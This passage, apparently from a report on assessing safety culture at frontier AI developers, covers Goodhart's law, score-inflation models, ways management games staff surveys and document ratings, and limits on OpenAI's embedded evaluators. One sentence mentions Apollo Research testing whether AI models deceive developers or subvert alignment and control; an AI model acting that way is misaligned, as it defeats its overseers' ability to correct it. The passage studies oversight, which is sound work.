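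At Snorre Alpha, underrepresentation is the better supported of the two faults, because the count of breaches on land and offshore is evidence for it, while the claim that answers were uncandid rests on inference. Neither Snorre Alpha nor the helicopter case shows how often culture surveys mislead, since researchers made the comparison only because an accident had happened. High scores followed by years of safe operation would have attracted less attention. But the helicopter crews, at least, had no published score to protect when they answered, so a survey can apparently miss a serious weakness even before publication gives anyone a reason to distort their answers.

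## Goodhart's law: why a score tells less once it matters

According to Goodhart's law, even a survey that works well may stop working once rewards and punishments depend on its results. The idea comes from economics, and most of the evidence for it comes from schools and universities. Nobody has yet tested it on the culture scores of frontier AI developers.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

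The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A central bank may notice that the money supply and prices have moved together for years. If it then limits the money supply to hold prices down, banks and borrowers may find other ways to lend and borrow, and the link breaks. Similarly, a link between high culture scores and low injury rates could break once a regulator began to inspect low scorers more often.

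The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the 1970s. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, he thought school tests were good indicators of achievement under normal teaching but poor ones when scores become the goal of teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart.

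The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about the growing scrutiny of British universities. She thought that audit did more than monitor them and had taken on "a life of its own". People often credit her sentence to Goodhart, as *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) does.

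Goodhart claimed that a link between two quantities breaks when someone relies on it for control. Campbell described a gradual effect, in which both the measurement and the thing being measured get worse as more depends on the measurement. Strathern's version, taken literally, would mean that a culture score stops being a good measure on the day it becomes a target. Campbell's version is more plausible, since a company with little to gain from a score has little reason to inflate it.

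British universities still provide examples. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), an article from a higher education think tank, describes academics and managers who optimise their teaching indicators and respond strategically to student satisfaction systems. Some academics did this to survive in a demanding system, and some managers did it to help their institution compete. Student satisfaction surveys resemble staff surveys of safety culture in that an institution's score depends on how other people choose to answer.

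### Four ways for a score to lose touch with culture

Goodhart's law covers several processes that need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, and more than one can affect the same score. They use "regulator" for whoever acts on the measure, which for a culture score could also be an investor or an insurer.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without dishonesty. Every score is partly luck, so anyone who picks the highest scorers is also selecting for luck. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to the AI developer with the best staff survey. The winner probably has a fairly good culture, but its survey may also have gone out in a cheerful week, or its unhappiest team may not have replied, so its culture is likely to be somewhat worse than its score indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact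 measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct. The user can apply Bayes' rule, which here means moving each score towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a link that holds for ordinary scores fails for very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is faster than the gauge was designed to measure. If the share of staff who say they feel safe raising concerns rises from 50% to 80%, the culture may well have improved. A figure of 99% might instead mean that the critics have left or that nobody dares to disagree. If a regulator had seen only companies between 50% and 80% and then rewarded the highest score, it would encourage companies to move into a range where it had no evidence of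 what the scores meant. The link can fail abruptly, which makes the failure harder to anticipate than ordinary bad luck.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to indicate. The annual reminder about whistleblower protection in the EU Code of Practice may be a reasonable sign of a healthy culture while only conscientious managers send one. If the European Commission made it compulsory, every company would send it, and it would no longer distinguish good cultures from bad ones, even though nobody had cheated.

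Even a successful policy can make a score less informative. Suppose a regulator makes every company train its managers to respond well to complaints. Cultures and scores both improve, but companies now differ less in how managers respond, so more of the remaining difference in scores comes from other things. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same effect in a school, where teaching pupils general test-taking skills may weaken the correlation between their results on two tests.

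Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody whose goals differ from the regulator's. In the classic story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A culture index that gave points for the number of safety concerns raised would encourage similar behavior. Managers could ask each team to file two trivial concerns a month, and the company's score would rise while the number of serious concerns raised stayed the same. People who invoke Goodhart's law usually mean this kind of inflation, which is also the kind that depends most on the stakes.

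### A model of score inflation

Economists have studied how much information such inflation destroys. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, assume that people differ in two ways: in what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how cheaply they can improve the result that others see. As the stakes rise, the result reveals more about their ability to improve it and less about how they would otherwise behave. Frankel and Kartik discuss credit scores, school tests and web searches, but a simplified version of their model can be applied to culture scores:

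S = q + m·g + e

Here S is a company's score, q is its true culture, g is its capacity to inflate its score, m is the stakes, and e is sampling noise, such as variation in which employees replied. In the simplest case q, g and e are independent, so companies with good cultures are neither better nor worse than others at inflating their scores.

The stakes multiply the capacity because a company weighs the value of each extra point against the effort and risk of gaining it. Suppose that each extra point is worth m to the company, and that inflating the score by b points takes effort and risk equivalent to b²/(2g), where g is the company's capacity to inflate the score. Each point then takes more effort and risk than the last, with the next one requiring roughly b/g. The company stops when this equals m, so b = m·g. Doubling either the stakes or the capacity therefore doubles the inflation.

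Suppose that true culture has a standard deviation of 10 points across companies, while capacity to inflate and sampling noise each have a standard deviation of 5. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured any of the three at AI companies. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the scores is 10² + 5²m² + 5², or 125 + 25m². Culture contributes 100 of that. The squared correlation between score and culture is therefore 100/(125 + 25m²), where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

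| Stakes (m) | Squared correlation of score with culture | Squared correlation of score with capacity to inflate | Expected true lead of a company scoring 15 points above average | Chance that the higher scorer of two companies has the better culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 12.0 points | 85% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 10.0 points | 80% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 6.7 points | 73% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 2.9 points | 64% |

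With no stakes, a company that scores 15 points above average should truly be about 12 points above average, because 15 × 0.80 = 12. The missing three points are the regressional effect. At m = 2, the same score implies a lead of only 6.7 points, and the chance that the company is above average at all drops from over 99% to about 81%. (The expected leads and percentages assume that all three quantities follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.) The score at m = 2 is exactly as good a guide to skill at inflating as to culture, and at m = 4 it mostly measures that skill.

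A company faces the combined stakes of everyone who uses its score. If a regulator's use of a survey creates stakes of m = 1, and investors then start using it and add another 1, the regulator's squared correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.44 even though its own rules have not changed. Frankel and Kartik call this an externality, because showing people's actions to more observers can make the existing observers' information worse.

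Under the model's bell curve, a higher score still means a better culture on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines what happens when the gap between measure and goal has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous gaps are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If that tail is heavier than the goal's own, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the very highest scores. Among nine companies, one that was willing to inflate its survey by 40 points would probably come top whatever its culture was like. For a reader who cares only about first place, one such company is therefore a bigger problem than moderate inflation by all nine.

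### Pass marks and rankings

If every company inflates its score by the same amount, the rankings don't change, but many more companies may reach a fixed pass mark. In the model, the squared correlation then stays at 0.80 however high the stakes are. Suppose the average score is 60 and the pass mark is 70. With the invented figures and no stakes, about 19% of companies pass. If all of them then inflate their scores by ten points, half pass, although no company's culture has changed.

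A regulator that knew how much scores were inflated could correct for it by raising the pass mark to 80. But it would need other evidence to work that out, since average scores could just as well have risen because cultures improved.

Equal inflation can also damage a ranking if scores have a ceiling. Two companies at 85 and 95 that each add 20 points will both end up at 100, which hides the difference between them. Frankel and Kartik note the same problem for tests with a maximum mark in a follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). Many staff surveys have such a ceiling because they report the percentage of employees who agree with a statement.

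When some companies can inflate their scores more than others, the ranking becomes unreliable. Suppose one company has a true culture of 70 and inflates its score by one point per unit of stakes (m), while another has a true culture of 62 and inflates by six. Ignoring noise, they score 71 and 68 at m = 1, so the ranking is correct. At m = 2 they score 72 and 74, so the worse company ranks higher. The regulator can't fix this by adjusting the pass mark, because correcting the ranking requires knowing how much each company inflates its score.

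### If good cultures inflate less, or more

In the model so far, a company's culture is unrelated to its capacity to inflate its score, which may well be wrong. A company that takes safety seriously may refuse to coach its staff before a survey. Frankel and Kartik give a similar example from online shopping, where sellers unscrupulous enough to pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. But a company with a good culture may also have proud and loyal employees who round their answers up when they know outsiders will see them. Similarly, pupils from better-off families tend to be both better prepared for school tests and better coached.

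If r is the correlation between culture and the capacity to inflate, the squared correlation between score and culture becomes (100 + 50mr)² / (100 × (125 + 25m² + 100mr)). With the same invented standard deviations, that gives:

| Stakes (m) | Good cultures inflate less (r = −0.5) | No relationship (r = 0) | Good cultures inflate more (r = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
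| 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

If companies with good cultures inflate their scores less, the score quickly becomes a worse measure of culture. At m = 4 it contains no information about culture, and beyond that point a higher score indicates a worse culture. Honest companies would then be at the bottom of the table because they inflated their scores less.

A publisher who looks only at the spread of the scores can also miss this decline. At m = 2 and r = −0.5, the variance of the scores is 125, the same as with no stakes, but the squared correlation has dropped from 0.80 to 0.20. The variance is unchanged because inflation has moved bad companies' scores closer to those of good ones, while differences in inflation have spread the scores out again.

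If companies with good cultures inflate their scores more than those with bad ones, inflation exaggerates real differences, and the score remains much more informative. Low stakes even improve it slightly, to 0.81 at m = 0.5, because the wider gap between good and bad cultures makes sampling noise matter less. A pass mark would still let through companies that did not deserve to pass.

It is unclear which of these cases fits AI companies. Willingness to mislead outsiders about safety is arguably part of a poor safety culture, and if so, coaching should be more common at companies with poor cultures. Generous answers that employees give without coaching could be more common in either good or poor cultures.

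### When higher stakes make a score better

The model leaves out real improvement. A company can raise its score by coaching its staff, but also by treating people better when they report a problem. Suppose each unit of stakes leads every company to improve its true culture by three points, on top of any inflation. At m = 2, every culture is six points better, but the squared correlation is still only 0.44. A publisher that wants safer companies might be content with that, unless managers had taken the effort away from safety work that the survey does not cover. An investor who wanted to know which company was best would learn less from the scores than before.

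Higher stakes can also make a score more informative. Reyes and colleagues studied the ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam that the government created to show how well schools were doing. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities adopted it as their entrance exam, at different times in different states. This meant that some students sat the exam with a university place at stake, while similar students in other states sat the same exam with little at stake for them.

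The change helped students from private schools, who have better access to exam preparation, and widened their lead over public school students by about 10%. The scores' correlation with whether students stayed at university and graduated also rose, by roughly 10% to 30% depending on the outcome, whereas Goodhart's law would suggest a fall. The private school students had improved on a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most on those that best predicted success at university. Results for later earnings were inconclusive because the data covered students too early in their careers.

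This is good evidence that Goodhart's law has exceptions, but it is unusual. Much other research on schools has found the teaching to the test that Shepard described, and sometimes cheating, which is one reason researchers such as Daniel Koretz have preferred low-stakes scores as a measure of learning.

The Brazilian result probably does not apply well to culture surveys. A student usually has to learn something to do better in an exam, and what she learns may be useful later. But an employee can improve her company's score by ticking a different box, without anyone becoming safer. The result may be more relevant to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a record of launches a company delayed because somebody raised a concern.

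### What a degraded score is still worth

An inflated score can still be useful. Even at m = 4, the higher scorer of two companies has the better culture 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a company chosen by coin toss. The danger is that people keep interpreting the score as they did before anyone had a reason to inflate it.

An example in Frankel and Kartik's follow-up paper shows how much a score's usefulness depends on how it is interpreted. Suppose there is no sampling noise, that culture and the capacity to inflate are independent and vary equally, and that a regulator decides how strictly to treat each company based on its score. A regulator who takes score differences at face value makes errors at least as large, on average, as one who ignores the scores and treats all companies alike. A regulator who discounts the scores for inflation, and keeps adjusting the discount as companies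 respond, would eventually count each point as 0.68 of a point. By Frankel and Kartik's formula, its average squared error would then be about 32% of what it would be without the scores.

The regulator could do slightly better by promising in advance to count each point as only 0.59, which would cut the error to about 29%. It would then underuse the scores it receives, but companies would gain less from each point, so they would inflate less and the scores would become more accurate. Near 0.68, lowering the weight removes more error by reducing inflation than it adds by underusing the scores.

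A regulator may be able to keep such a promise, but an insurer would find it harder. Once the scores were available, an insurer that gave them less weight than they deserved would set less accurate premiums than its competitors, so each insurer would go back to using them fully. Frankel and Kartik expect the same of colleges that compete for students. Each college would tend to make full use of test results, which would make admissions less accurate for all of them.

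Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025), in *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, show that, under broad assumptions, a college is never worse off for requiring test scores, because it can decide how to use them. Similarly, a regulator can give little weight to a culture score it doubts. Newspaper readers, however, are likely to take a company's grade at face value, because they cannot tell how much it is inflated.

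## How management can raise a score without improving the culture

A company can inflate its culture score more when it controls more of the assessment. A company that runs its own staff survey controls nearly all of it, because it hires the consultancy, approves the questions, chooses when the survey runs and decides which staff receive it. When outsiders grade the company from public documents, it loses most of those choices but still writes the documents.

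Gaming means raising a score by means that do not improve the thing measured. Management can act on at least eight parts of an assessment:

| Part of the assessment | How the score can rise | What real improvement would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Management hires a lenient assessor, or publishes the best of several results | A strict assessor whom management did not choose finds a better culture than before |
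| Questions | Awkward questions disappear | Answers to the awkward questions get better |
| Timing | The survey goes out in a good week | Scores hold up in the weeks before a launch |
| People sampled | Unhappy groups do not receive the survey | Those groups become less unhappy |
| Coaching of respondents | Managers tell staff what to answer | Managers treat complaints better, and staff notice without being told |
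| Access to documents and staff | The assessor meets people whom management picked | People picked at random give the same account |
| Wording of public policies | The company adds sentences that match the criteria | Staff use the policy and managers keep to it |
| Behavioural indicators, such as counts of concerns | Staff reclassify, delay or pad the entries | Serious concerns come in early and lead to changes |

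Managers may do most of these things without meaning to mislead anyone. A personnel department may run its survey in January because December is busy, and leave out contractors because another firm employs them. The score is just as wrong either way, and only evidence of what managers knew or said can show that they meant to mislead. The clearest documented cases come from hospitals, a university and a review website. No case is known from a frontier AI developer, which is unsurprising because no such developer is known to have published a staff survey.

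### The assessor, the questions and the date

A company can raise its published score by commissioning several assessments of its culture and publishing only the best result. If three consultancies are unbiased but their scores vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the three will be about 4 points too high on average. A company that surveys its staff every month and publishes only the best score of the year gains about 8 points, if the monthly errors have the same standard deviation and are independent. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many assessments the company ran.

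An assessor may also have helped the company prepare. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, whose criteria the AI Safety Index also uses. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third with 24%. This is not evidence of favouritism, and SaferAI published its reasons for every score so that others could check them. But an organisation that knows the criteria can help a client write a document that meets them, and the client's score then partly reflects the quality of the advice.

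Dropping a question can raise a score as much as changing the assessor can. If 80% of staff answer each of four questions favourably, but only 30% answer favourably when asked whether managers ever delay a launch over safety, the average is 70%. Dropping the launch question raises it to 80%. The company may have a plausible excuse for dropping it, such as that few employees see launch decisions. Measure 8.3 of the EU Code of Practice adds a motive, because only favourable findings count under that measure.

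The date of a survey can affect the score because safety conflicts with other goals more at some times than others. Staff who answer just after a holiday may have forgotten how the last launch went. Announcing the date can also change the conditions being measured. In March 2003, the government measured waiting times in English accident and emergency departments over a single week announced in advance. According to a British Medical Association survey, many departments brought in agency staff or arranged extra shifts for that week. Patients did wait less, but the figures were a poor guide to the rest of the year.

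### Who answers, and what managers tell them

Glassdoor is a website where employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. The Wall Street Journal's *Companies Manipulate Glassdoor by Inflating Rankings and Pressuring Employees* (2019) analysed millions of reviews and found over 400 companies that suddenly received far more reviews than usual in at least one month. Five-star ratings made up 45% of the reviews in those months, compared with 25% in the six months before and after.

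A jump in good reviews does not prove manipulation. Glassdoor allows employers to ask their staff for reviews, and contented employees may not write one until somebody asks, so the new reviews could make the rating more representative. The newspaper had better evidence of manipulation at some companies. It reported that the chief executive of Guaranteed Rate, an American mortgage lender, responded to a run of bad reviews by having his team enlist employees who were likely to post good ones. The company's rating rose from 2.6 to 4.1. If the rating is a simple average, about five new five-star reviews for every three existing reviews would produce that rise, even if the company treated its employees no differently.

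A company that runs a staff survey can select its respondents less visibly, by choosing who is on the mailing list. Suppose an AI developer has 700 employees, of whom 75% feel safe raising concerns, and 300 contractors, of whom 45% do. Across all 1,000 people the figure is 66%, below the AI Safety Index's 70% mark. If the company surveys only its employees, it reports 75% and passes.

Managers can also raise a score by influencing how people answer. In May 2008 the BBC published a recording of staff in Kingston University's psychology department talking to students about the National Student Survey. Final-year students rate their courses in this survey, and the results feed into league tables. One lecturer warned the students that if Kingston came bottom, nobody would want to employ them. Staff also told students to consider giving a five to anything they thought deserved a four out of five,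 because students elsewhere were doing the same. The funding council that oversaw the survey excluded the department's results that year.

The recording is unusually direct evidence of coaching, but it comes from one department and does not show how many students changed their answers. The lecturers' appeal to the students' own interest is the tactic most likely to carry over to AI companies, where many employees own shares. A manager could coach a team without threatening anyone, by reminding them that customers will read the results.

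The effect of coaching also depends on how the publisher reports the answers. Coaching that moves answers from four to five on a five-point scale raises the average but not the percentage who agree, because both answers count as agreement. To raise that percentage, managers would have to persuade people who had chosen three. Either shift is easier to see if the publisher releases the full distribution of answers.

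### Counts and deadlines

The English health service is a warning against trusting records of behaviour too far, although they look harder to fake than opinions and regulators often prefer them. In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined a system in which the government published ratings of hospitals and ambulance services, from zero to three stars, and managers of poor performers risked losing their jobs. They compared the reported results with audits, inspections and evidence given to Parliament, but did not run an experiment or a survey.

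The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. But some of the gains in the health service came from the way staff kept the records. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to get under the limit. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours, because the wait was measured only from when the patient came in.

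One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood cite evidence that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found evidence of deliberate misreporting at three and reporting errors at many more. These findings don't show that the targets achieved nothing, but they do mean that the fall from 23% to 5.3% shouldn't be taken at face value.

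An AI company that promises to resolve 90% of reported safety concerns within 30 days could meet its target in similar ways. A team could discuss a concern informally and register it only once it had an answer, much as the hospitals kept patients in ambulances. It could close a difficult case on day 29 and open a new one for the unfinished work. It could log a serious incident as an ordinary software bug. Or it could deal promptly with new concerns and neglect last year's, which no longer affect the figure. An assessor would learn more by picking 20 closed cases at random and asking the people who raised them what had changed.

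### Scoring a culture from documents

Most outside ratings of AI companies use documents, so a company influences them mainly through what it writes. SaferAI's evaluation is a good example because Stelling and colleagues published their rubric, the passages they relied on and their reasoning. They scored each framework, a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks, on 65 weighted criteria. One of these is that the company "has a strong risk culture".

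A framework earns credit on that criterion if it contains a commitment to building a strong risk culture or some components of one, such as risk training, safety drills and continual updates to the framework. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A score of 75% means that the framework covers the subject in substantial detail and that implementation appears thorough, with minor gaps.

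NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops AI models, received the highest score on the criterion, 75%. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers, and product managers", with training and open dialogue on ethics. NVIDIA also mentioned safety drills, interviews with engineering teams to pick up early warning signs, and regular communication with employees. In the passages SaferAI quoted, NVIDIA did not say how many people had been trained or what any interview had led to. Anthropic scored 50% for mandatory training in information security. xAI also scored 50%, for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI, although such a survey would collect forecasts rather than opinions about the company's culture. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

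The criterion barely affects the overall result. It is one of three under culture, which counts for 10% of risk governance, which in turn counts for a quarter of the total. NVIDIA's 75% therefore contributed about 0.6 points to its overall score of 16%. A change in one criterion has a much larger effect on the culture score. NVIDIA's was 37%, since it also scored 25% for the tone set by its leaders and 10% for speak-up culture, where it mentioned communication channels but no clear protection for people who use them. If it adopted clauses like Anthropic's on anonymous reporting and retaliation, which earned 90%, its culture score would rise to about 63%. A lawyer could draft such clauses quickly, but employees would need longer to decide whether to trust them.

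Stelling and colleagues scored only this text for three reasons. A framework is a formal, continuing commitment, whereas a model card (a published description of one model) or a research paper may record something the company did once. Companies also publish very different amounts, so counting everything could favour the larger ones, and even one company's model cards vary in detail. Finally, the researchers chose practices they think companies should document publicly, so that regulators and the public can examine the plans before a risk materialises.

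These reasons support rating commitments this way more than they support treating the result as a measure of culture. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong practices but sparse documentation, and overrate one that promises a lot and does not follow through. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share evaluation results. They also warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation.

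There is little sign so far that companies are writing their frameworks to score well on this rubric. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, and the changes that Stelling and colleagues recorded lowered both companies' scores. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and lost credit for having bodies that advise management. The councils may have carried on as before, in which case the score fell without any change in practice, and a later edit could raise it just as easily.

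The twelve companies could also have raised their scores by copying from each other. A framework that combined the best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The highest actual score was Anthropic's 34%. One likely obstacle to copying is the legal risk of making firm promises. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. SaferAI gives more credit for "will" than for "may", so earning many of its points means accepting some legal risk. Promises about culture are probably an exception, since a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had not embedded risk-aware practices in daily work.

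AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 whistleblowing policy with a group of experts and sent the findings to the company's leaders. OpenAI (2026) then published a revised version that January, which AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Six months later, the AI Safety Index scored OpenAI's policy slightly below those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, perhaps because it used different criteria or because the other policies had changed. A better policy helps employees because they can hold the company to it, but whether the culture also improved depends on what happens to the people who use the policy.

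### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Fitting a rubric and improving are sometimes the same thing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. It has appeared three times, and its average score has gone up and down:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Main features of the method |
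|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 indicators, but companies submitted reports that could include new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators, including new ones on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring |

Between the first two editions, the average rose by 21 points. During the 2024 exercise, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If each disclosure earned a point, these disclosures account for most of the rise, and the average without them would have been about 41. The remaining four points or so could reflect earlier improvement, a different set of companies, or facts that the researchers missed in 2023 and the companies pointed out in 2024.

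Companies may have disclosed these things only because the Index covers them, but the Index measures disclosure, so they did become more transparent. A culture score is different because a company that publishes a new paragraph about its risk culture has become more open about its policy, but its culture may not have changed.

The fall to 40 is harder to interpret. The Stanford team took it as a decline in transparency. But the new edition had different indicators, and it included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If companies had learned to satisfy the old indicators without becoming more open in general, their scores would drop when the indicators changed. Stricter indicators would lower scores too, even if no company had gamed the old ones. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to score the same companies in the same year under both sets of indicators.

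Companies could satisfy the 2025 indicators, as IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Quoting an official document did not guarantee a point. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the entry on how OpenAI acquires its training data scored zero, even though it quotes the company's own account of public information, material from partners, and data from users and trainers. An index of safety culture could demand as much detail, but a detailed account of a policy would still not show how managers behave.

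So most of the rise in 2024 was probably a real gain in openness, prompted by the rubric. The three averages are not enough to determine how long that gain lasted or how much of the later fall was real.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An assessor who works inside the company can examine more than its documents, but depends on the company for access. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 study models and safeguards, not culture, so their case shows only how access can shape findings. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* argues that outside assessment gives additional protection against "self-confirmation".

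Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, has published the most about the terms of its access. The pilot announced in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) places six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

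*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes further terms. Apollo cannot publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain the effect of the redaction.

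The other assessors have different limits. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will begin with one large training run, a scope OpenAI acknowledged is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Critics compared all this with a September 2026 promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", Boise State Public Radio reported. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and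 sets different terms for each. The magazine disclosed that its publisher is suing OpenAI. thezvi welcomed the pilots as a first step but pointed out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Apollo Research had asked for more access seven weeks before the pilot. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model as much as on the model. Those norms are close to what a culture assessment would study.

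OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI's announcement to ITPro readers similarly lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible engineers. It also said its procedures have to balance access with security and confidentiality. That is a fair point about model weights or code, and nothing in the published terms shows that OpenAI wrote them to hide bad findings.

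The same terms would distort a study of culture even if everyone acted in good faith. Suppose that 30% of a company's staff are afraid to raise concerns, and an assessor interviews 20 of them. If she picks the 20 at random from all staff, and frightened people admit their fear, the chance that she finds none is less than 0.1%. If the company instead picks the 20 for their knowledge and seniority, and only 5% of such people are afraid, the chance rises to about 36%.

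The attestation rule would cause a second problem. An assessor who hears about a flaw in a monitoring system may be able to confirm it by testing the system. If several employees tell her they are afraid of their manager, she can do little to check this except ask other employees, so she might need the company to attest that its staff are afraid before she could publish the finding. Under terms like Apollo's, she could at least report that the company had refused to attest.

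## Why employees may not answer candidly

Even an assessor who can choose her own interviewees, or send a questionnaire to everyone, depends on what people decide to tell her. Employees may distort their answers, sometimes without realising it, and the unhappiest may not answer at all. Psychologists have measured these effects mainly in personality tests, so their size in a safety culture survey is uncertain. For frontier AI developers, the only evidence is contracts, dismissals and public statements, which show that staff have reasons to be careful but not how much they would change their answers.

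### Impression management and self-deception

Socially desirable responding means answering in a way that makes one look good, to others or to oneself, instead of accurately. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided it into two forms. In impression management, people do this deliberately. For example, an engineer who thinks her manager buries complaints ticks "agree" when a survey asks whether managers act on them. In self-deceptive enhancement, people believe their inaccurate answers. The engineer's colleague sincerely ticks the same box, although nobody acted on his last three complaints.

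Researchers often measure self-deception and impression management with a questionnaire of 40 statements that people rate on a seven-point scale. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives a sample statement for each. Strong agreement with "I am a completely rational person" suggests self-deception, because nobody is completely rational. Denying ever laughing at a dirty joke suggests impression management, because most people do laugh at them and know it.

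Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, tested the distinction between self-deception and impression management in three studies. In the first, existing scales of desirable responding fell into two groups that matched these two forms. In the second, this division fitted the data better than a rival one between claiming good qualities and denying bad ones. In the third, 100 people answered under anonymous or public conditions. When answers were public, average scores rose most on the scales most closely tied to impression management.

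Anonymity should therefore help mainly with impression management. People have little reason to flatter themselves on purpose if no reader can connect the answers with them, but those who have deceived themselves will give the same answers either way. Unlike a personality test, a culture survey also produces a company score, which is published even when individual answers are anonymous. An employee who wants her company to look good can therefore still inflate her answers.

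Impression management and self-deception are also hard to separate. Lautenschlager and Flaherty (1990), in *Computer Administration of Questions*, varied people's anonymity and whether they answered on a computer or on paper. They expected only impression management scores to change, but self-deception scores changed too. Meston, Heiman and colleagues (1998), in *Socially Desirable Responding and Sexuality Self-Reports*, questioned 504 people anonymously about their sex lives and found that both impression management and self-deception still correlated with the answers. For example, people who scored high on impression management reported less sexual experience. They may have underreported it even in an anonymous survey, or people who say they never laugh at dirty jokes may really have less sexual experience.

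Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* acknowledges that measures of desirable responding mix up a person's answering style with what that person is actually like, and that nobody has solved this problem. So a publisher can't give staff one of these measures and subtract the result from the culture score, because the correction might penalise a company for employing people who really do follow the rules.

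Paulhus recommended controlling for impression management in personality tests but not for self-deception. Whether a culture survey should control for self-deception depends on what the publisher wants to know. If staff sincerely but wrongly believe that their company would delay a launch for safety, their answers are a fair report of the safety climate, which consists of shared perceptions, but a bad guide to what would happen shortly before a launch. This may be what went wrong with the survey at Snorre Alpha, in which case a promise of anonymity would not have helped.

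### How far people shift their answers

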